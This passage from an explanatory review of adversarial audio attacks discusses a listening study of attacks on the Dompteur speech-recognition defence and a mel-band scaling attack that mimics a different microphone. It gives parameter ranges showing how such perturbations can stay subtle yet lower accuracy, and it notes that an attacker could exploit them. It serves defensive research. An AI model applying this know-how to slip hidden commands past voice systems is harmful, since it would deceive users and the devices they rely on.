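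Eisenhofer and colleagues then asked 355 people, recruited online, to rate sound quality from 0 to 100. Each person heard two sets of speech, two of music and two of birdsong. Each set had six versions of the same recording: the original, a deliberately noisy version, an attack on the unprotected system, and attacks on Dompteur at margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB. They chose the least noisy attacks they had for the 12 dB margin, which made the test harder for their own defence.

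The version people heard accounted for about 76% of the variation in their ratings, and Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that the attacks on Dompteur were clearly audible. The 76% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes the difference between the original and a version made to sound bad. The SNRs support the conclusion more directly, since noise stronger than the speech is hard to miss. Headphone users gave only slightly higher ratings than loudspeaker users, probably because much of the noise was so strong.

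The listeners had the original as a reference, so the test measured how much damage they could hear, not whether they would suspect an attack. At the larger margins, many people would probably find the recording odd even without the original, because it contains more noise than speech. But Dompteur does not stop every attack, and at the smaller margins nearly all of them succeeded. Making the noise louder also doesn't help if the system acts on a command before anyone listens to the recording.

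### Changes that sound like a different microphone

An attacker may also choose a change that has an innocent explanation. In their 2026 attack, Dettmer and colleagues multiply each mel band by a fixed factor, which imitates the effect of a different microphone or room. They propose it mainly to test whether classifiers can cope with ordinary recording conditions, but an attacker could use it too.

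The factor for each band lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If the bands hold magnitudes, an ε of 0.1 can lower a band by up to 0.9 dB or raise it by up to 0.8 dB. An ε of 0.5 allows changes from −6 to +3.5 dB, enough to make a recording noticeably duller or brighter, and an ε of 1 can silence a band completely. If the bands hold power, the decibel changes are half as large, but an ε of 1 can still silence a band.

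Accuracy fell even at small values of ε, where Dettmer and colleagues consider the changes hard to notice. They also think the filtered recordings sound more natural than conventional attacks, because rhythm and timing stay intact. They posted examples online but left a listening study comparing them with noise-based attacks for future work.

If that study plays the original and the filtered version side by side, people may well notice the change in tone at larger values of ε. Someone who hears only the filtered version cannot know how bright the original sounded, so the study would also need to play filtered recordings on their own.
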